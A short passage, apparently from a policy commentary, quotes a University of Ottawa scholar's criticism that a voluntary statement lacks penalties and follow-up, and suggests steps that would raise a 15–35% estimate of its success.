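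Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the statement's contents, but that it provides no penalties and no people to follow up, and that voluntary standards have failed before. The signatories could address part of his criticism without a new law by naming an organisation to run the repository and setting a date for its first results. Either step would be a good reason to raise the 15–35% estimate.
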